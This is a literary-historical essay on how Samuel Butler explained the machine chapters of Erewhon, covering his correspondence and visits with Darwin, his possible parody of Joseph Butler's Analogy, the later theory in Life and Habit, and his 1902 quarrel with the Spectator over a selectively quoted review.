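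Later journalists were more willing to treat Butler as a prophet. A writer in *The Spectator* (1919) imagined his delight at finding that Bolshevik poetry had fulfilled "his predictions of the worship of the Machine". This was partly a joke, and the scholar in *Erewhon* had feared servitude more than worship. In 1935, for the centenary of Butler's birth, New Zealand's *Evening Post* printed an article titled "A Prophet Among the Machines".

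Atmore goes further and takes the scholar's arguments seriously as philosophy. The scholar suggests at one point that sensation comes down to mechanical or chemical operations in the body. Atmore adds that if consciousness is a response to sensation and a way of organising it, then a machine made up of such operations could in principle be conscious. He identifies this as the position now known as Strong AI.

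## Butler's explanations, from 1872 to 1902

### The letter to Darwin

Butler first explained the machine chapters in a private letter of 11 May 1872 to Darwin, whom some critics thought he had mocked. He wrote that he had originally developed the idea of machines replacing mankind "for mere fun", without "a particle of serious meaning". When he put it into *Erewhon*, he wanted to show how easily an ingenious writer can defend an absurd proposition by distorting things a little and departing from strict scientific method. He was also targeting the theologian Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by likening God's government in scripture to the course of nature.

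He gave Darwin several reasons for hiding this. The novel already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and he dared not add "another half ounce". An explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and he was relying on its plausibility to help the book. He thought the chapters were funnier without one, and the drier part before them needed some relief. A puzzle also makes people think for themselves, as advertisers knew when they painted "Who's Griffiths?" on walls. (Griffiths made safes.)

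Butler's reasons are believable, partly because most of them don't make him look good. He admits that he wanted to amuse people and sell books. But the letter is also full of flattery. Butler called himself incapable of forming a scientific opinion worth a moment's consideration and told Darwin that nothing could shake Darwin's position, yet less than six years later he was attacking that position in print.

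Samuel Butler told Darwin that his target was Joseph Butler, although Darwin had put a quotation from Joseph Butler's *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin* in 1860. If Samuel Butler had invented this explanation to please Darwin, he would probably have chosen a different book, so the choice is slight evidence that he was telling the truth.

### The visits to Down

Butler asked Darwin not to answer, but Darwin did, in a reply that is now lost. Darwin seems to have shown Butler's letter to someone, because he pencilled "Please Return this" at the top of it. He also invited Butler to Down, his house in Kent. Emma Darwin's diary records the visit on 19 May, when the sculptor Thomas Woolner and his wife were there too. According to Jones, Darwin was "very civil and complimentary about Erewhon".

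On 30 May Butler thanked Darwin for his hospitality and promised him the second edition. He had not sent the first because he was unsure how far Darwin would approve of it, and Darwin then wrote to say he had already ordered a copy. Butler said he had made clear in the new preface that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". Most of the letter concerned drawings of dogs by Arthur May, a boy Butler knew, which Darwin used later that year in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals*.

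Butler visited Down again in November, at the invitation of Darwin's son Francis. This time he thought Darwin received him rather coldly, though he felt the coldness had worn off by the end of the visit. Jones suggests that Darwin may have been unwell or that Butler may have imagined the coldness, and does not connect it with the machines.

He also says that Butler was never invited again, but Darwin was still friendly the following spring. On 1 April 1873, Darwin wrote that he would have been glad to see Butler at lunch or dinner if Butler had been well enough to come. Darwin had just read *The Fair Haven*. He admired how thoroughly Butler could "assume the character" of the man he was pretending to be, and thought Butler could write a really good novel. The website Darwin Online reproduces the letter alongside Jones's *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue* (1912).

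Darwin wrote warmly to Butler in 1865, two years after Butler's newspaper article, and had him to stay in 1872, when the novel was new. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, still in circulation, that the article offended Darwin. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, a short entry on an American history website, describes the 1863 article and ends: "Darwin was offended." The entry cites George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). The two men did fall out, but only at the end of the 1870s, over evolution and a book about Darwin's grandfather. The claim may come from misdating that quarrel.

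### The preface of June 1872

Butler told the public less than he had told Darwin. In the *Preface to Second Edition* he professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory and said he had only himself to blame for the misunderstanding. He had felt sure readers would miss his intention, but had not wanted to weaken the chapters by explaining them. He was surprised that no reviewer had thought of the book that such a "specious misuse of analogy" seemed most naturally aimed at. He would not name the book and supposed the hint would be enough. The hint probably was enough for clergymen, who had long read the *Analogy* as a standard work.

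If Butler was sure that everyone would miss the point, he can hardly have been surprised when they did. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, remarks that a satirist who expects everyone to miss the point "is writing in the wrong genre". That is a little harsh, because Butler was joking through much of the preface. When he apologised for his faulty Latin, he praised the art of writing things that "shall sound right and yet be wrong". He had described the machine chapters to Darwin in much the same way.

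Butler took more seriously the complaint, made by some people whose opinions he respected, that he had denied that men are responsible for their actions. He called anyone who denied this responsibility "an enemy who deserves no quarter" and added to the chapter on Malcontents to prevent further misunderstanding. He was probably thinking of the *Spectator*, whose reviewer had accused him of treating responsibility as a fiction. If Butler meant what he said in the preface, he did not agree with the scholar about the engine driver's lack of choice.

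### How the machines could parody the *Analogy*

Joseph Butler's opening chapter, on life after death, shows how the parody could work. He points out that human beings pass through states as different as the womb and adulthood, and that worms turn into flies. He argues that it would therefore be natural for people to exist after death in a state as different from this life as this life is from the womb, and that nothing proves death destroys a person's powers. In his introduction, he argues that when a great deal is at stake, a sensible man acts even on a modest probability.

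The Erewhonian scholar reasons in the same way. In a passage that Atmore quotes at length, he argues that since consciousness had an unlikely origin, a "new phase of mind" might also arise, as different from every known kind as an animal's mind is from a vegetable's. He finds "no security" in the machines' present lack of consciousness, so he thinks it safer to stop them. Both writers use a surprising change in the past to make a stranger one in the future seem natural, and then count the lack of disproof in its favour. A reader who laughs at the Erewhonians for banning watches might wonder whether this kind of reasoning is any better when it is about the soul.

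An admirer of Joseph Butler would answer that Butler assumes that God exists and offers the analogy as support, whereas the scholar has almost nothing but analogies. The parody therefore does more damage to the method of arguing by analogy than to the whole case for Christianity.

There is a second resemblance, which Samuel Butler never mentioned. Joseph Butler argues that eyes and limbs are instruments a person uses, much like a microscope or a walking stick, so losing them does not destroy the person. The Erewhonian who replies to the scholar reverses this and treats the stick as a limb.

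Reviewers understandably missed all this, because the scholar talks like a naturalist, not a theologian. In the chapter that Fineman (1999) posted as *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*, the scholar even claims that many links between kinds of machine once existed and have perished, which is how Darwin explained the gaps between species. Atmore suggests Paley as the target, which is also possible, since Samuel Butler cites Paley's argument from design elsewhere in the novel. The parody fits Joseph Butler, Paley and Darwin, so readers can't tell from it alone which of them the author had in mind.

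The *Spectator*'s reviewer came closer to Butler's meaning than Butler's complaint suggests. He noticed the attack on long trains of reasoning and took The Book of the Machines for a mock Bible. Elsewhere in the review, discussing the Erewhonians' gods, he even protested that the author had no argument against faith except "a faint argument from analogy". He evidently never considered that the author might be accusing a famous Christian writer of the same weakness.

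### A joke that became a theory

In *Unconscious Memory* (1880, available on Project Gutenberg), Butler gave a different account of where the idea came from. By then he had turned against Darwin and wanted to show that he had reached his own theory of heredity independently of Ewald Hering, a Prague professor who had published almost the same theory in 1870.

In this account, Butler had started from a real question: if all living things descend from a few germs, where did the germs come from? He wondered whether life might be only very complicated machinery. A cat will pounce on a clockwork mouse because it looks and moves like a live one, and if someone built a toy that could respond to every emergency of life, people would have to call it alive. Perhaps, he thought, a man was only a toy mouse that ran for seventy or eighty years. If so, machines might also become complicated enough to be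 alive, and he wrote the 1863 article from this inference.

This partly conflicts with his assurance to Darwin that he had developed the idea without any serious meaning. Butler recalled in 1880 that there was "plenty of amusement" in the idea but that he knew he would have to abandon it sooner or later. He had believed more in the view that machines are limbs, and thought it the best way to see them when he was writing *Erewhon*. He gave it only a couple of pages there, partly because he had lost his copy of the article and partly because the other view was funnier. So he never claimed, in 1872 or in 1880, to have expected machines to take over. But he did not tell Darwin in his letter that the joke had come from a problem he took seriously.

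The later account is not entirely reliable either. Butler admitted that he could not remember exactly what he had thought in 1863. He wrote that he had left the first view "at once" for the second, but he was still publishing an enlarged version of the first in July 1865. We cannot tell from the 1863 article whether he was in earnest. In its opening lines he appeals to analogy and proposes to make people "think seriously" about the future of the human race, but he could also have written that as a hoax.

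Butler does not say in these chapters of *Unconscious Memory* that he had aimed the machines at the *Analogy*, and he did not mention it in his preface of 1901 either. These omissions cast some doubt on the explanation he gave in 1872, but in 1880 he was explaining how he had arrived at a theory of heredity, and an old joke about theology had little to do with that.

After finishing *The Fair Haven*, Samuel Butler decided to look at limbs as machines that living things had somehow made for their own use. He asked how they could have done this without knowing it, and his answer was habit. As Allen explains, Butler's example in *Life and Habit* was a pianist who can play a difficult piece while holding a conversation, because long practice has made the playing unconscious. But an embryo has had no practice at growing eyes, unless its ancestors' experience counts as its own.

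Butler then remembered and reread what Joseph Butler had written on personal identity. He reasoned that if a man of eighty is the same person as the baby he once was, then the baby can tell its parents, "I was you only a few months ago." The same reasoning leads back through every generation to the first living cell. On this view, offspring inherit instincts and bodily structures by unconsciously remembering what they did as their own ancestors. Butler had reached this view by about the spring of 1874, and he published it in *Life and Habit* in 1877.

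Joseph Butler's piece on personal identity was one of two short dissertations he printed at the end of the volume containing the *Analogy*. Samuel Butler therefore knew that volume well enough to remember something from the back of it, which makes his explanation to Darwin more credible. He also treated the dissertation much as he said he had treated the *Analogy*, by pushing its reasoning to a conclusion that would have appalled its author, although this time he believed the conclusion himself.

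### Whether to believe the disclaimer

Allen doubts what Butler said in 1872 because Butler, in *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887), described everything else he had written on biology as a development of the machine chapter. Allen concludes that Butler had known "pretty well" what he was doing in *Erewhon*, which was to break down the distinction between living things and machines. But Allen also quotes Butler's admission that he did not yet "fully know what I was driving at". The admission suggests that Butler wrote the chapters largely as a joke and only later discovered how much he could do with them.

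Butler was probably sincere when he denied mocking Darwin and called the rule of the machines absurd, but he probably exaggerated when he said the idea had never had any serious meaning. It is harder to judge whether he intended to parody the *Analogy*. The parody works, he knew the book, and he named it within weeks of *Erewhon*'s publication, but we have only his word that he had it in mind while writing.

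In the *Preface to the Revised Edition*, Butler was more specific than in 1887. He wrote that the view of machines as limbs had "ultimately led" him to the theory in *Life and Habit*, which he still thought "quite sound". *The Machinate Literary Animal* (Neill, 2014) reports that the philosopher who outlines this theory in the revised edition repeats *Life and Habit* almost word for word. The Erewhonians have banned meat, and the philosopher argues that they have no better reason to eat vegetables than animals. Since they would starve without either, they repeal the ban.

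So in 1901 Butler took a theory he believed and drew a ridiculous conclusion from it. A silly argument in *Erewhon* is therefore poor evidence that he rejected the ideas behind it. Neill thinks that neither Erewhonian view of machines "quite anchors the satire", and that Butler measures both against common sense.

By 1901 Butler was not particularly proud of his second preface. He blamed it on inexperience and "a head somewhat turned by unexpected success". He did not say what embarrassed him, but it may have been the jokes or the homage to Darwin, whose theory he had since criticised in several books. He neither repeated nor withdrew his explanation of the machines.

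He also wrote that there was "no central idea underlying *Erewhon*", unlike its new sequel, *Erewhon Revisited*, in which everything follows from one supposed miracle. His claim is plausible because he had assembled the first novel from separate articles. It counts against the *Spectator*'s attempt in 1872 to find one sceptical doctrine behind the whole book, though Butler could still have had a specific target in the machine chapters.

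### The dispute with the *Spectator*, February 1902

Butler's last public argument about *Erewhon* was over the word "favourable", which he had used in the 1901 preface to describe the *Spectator*'s 1872 review. A reviewer challenged that description on 8 February 1902 in The Spectator's *Erewhon Revisited Twenty Years Later* (1902). Most of the notice was about the sequel, which the reviewer found clever but coarser than the original and never wanted to open again. The reviewer then pointed out that the 1872 review had been "anything but favourable", except in recognising the author's literary power.

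As evidence, the reviewer quoted the old review's remarks about men's "highest moods" and about readers ending up "nowhere". The reviewer added that if this was praise, it could only be because it "rightly" described Butler's object and "correctly" indicated the result he intended. The reviewer also wrote that Butler said the old review had greatly encouraged him, but Butler had only given it much of the credit for the book's success.

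The paper printed his reply a week later. Butler explained that he had called the review favourable because it and the *Pall Mall Gazette* article had "at once lifted the book" to the position it still held. He had never said that he liked everything in the review, and he "disliked extremely" the remarks the reviewer had quoted. He was angriest about the words "rightly" and "correctly", because the reviewer had used them to endorse what Butler considered "a very disgraceful imputation".

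Butler quoted another passage to show that the critic of 1872 had understood him. In his version, the critic says that the author seems to want to impress upon his readers "the wisdom of quietly taking your notions of what is best" from the society around them. The original sentence is much less friendly. In it, the critic first says that the author seems to want to impress on his readers "the hollowness of all the higher creeds", whether in ethics, religion or philosophy, and only then mentions the wisdom of following society. Butler left out the hollow creeds and the end of the sentence, where the critic adds that people should do this without inventing fictions about the power of the understanding to see any further. He apparently marked neither omission.

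The cuts change the meaning a great deal. The critic said that the author had emptied out people's beliefs and left them only conformity. Butler presented the shortened sentence as a correct account of his "object", which was to uphold "the current conscience of a man's best peers" as the safest moral guide. He insisted that he had always intended this, although six months earlier he had written that the book had no central idea. The two statements are compatible if he meant that *Erewhon* had a moral but no unifying design.

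Butler was probably not quoting from memory, since most of what he kept matches the original almost word for word. He may have felt free to skip a phrase he disliked, but he was using the passage to prove what the critic had thought of his purpose, and the missing words were the critic's main charge. He also shortened the next sentence, about the high Ydgrunites, cutting the critic's remark that they defy Mrs Grundy when they have ample reason. The remark would have helped Butler, since he allowed for exceptions to his own rule.

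The editor added below the letter that he was glad to publish it but could not honestly say the reviewer had treated Butler unfairly. Butler died four months later, on 18 June 1902.
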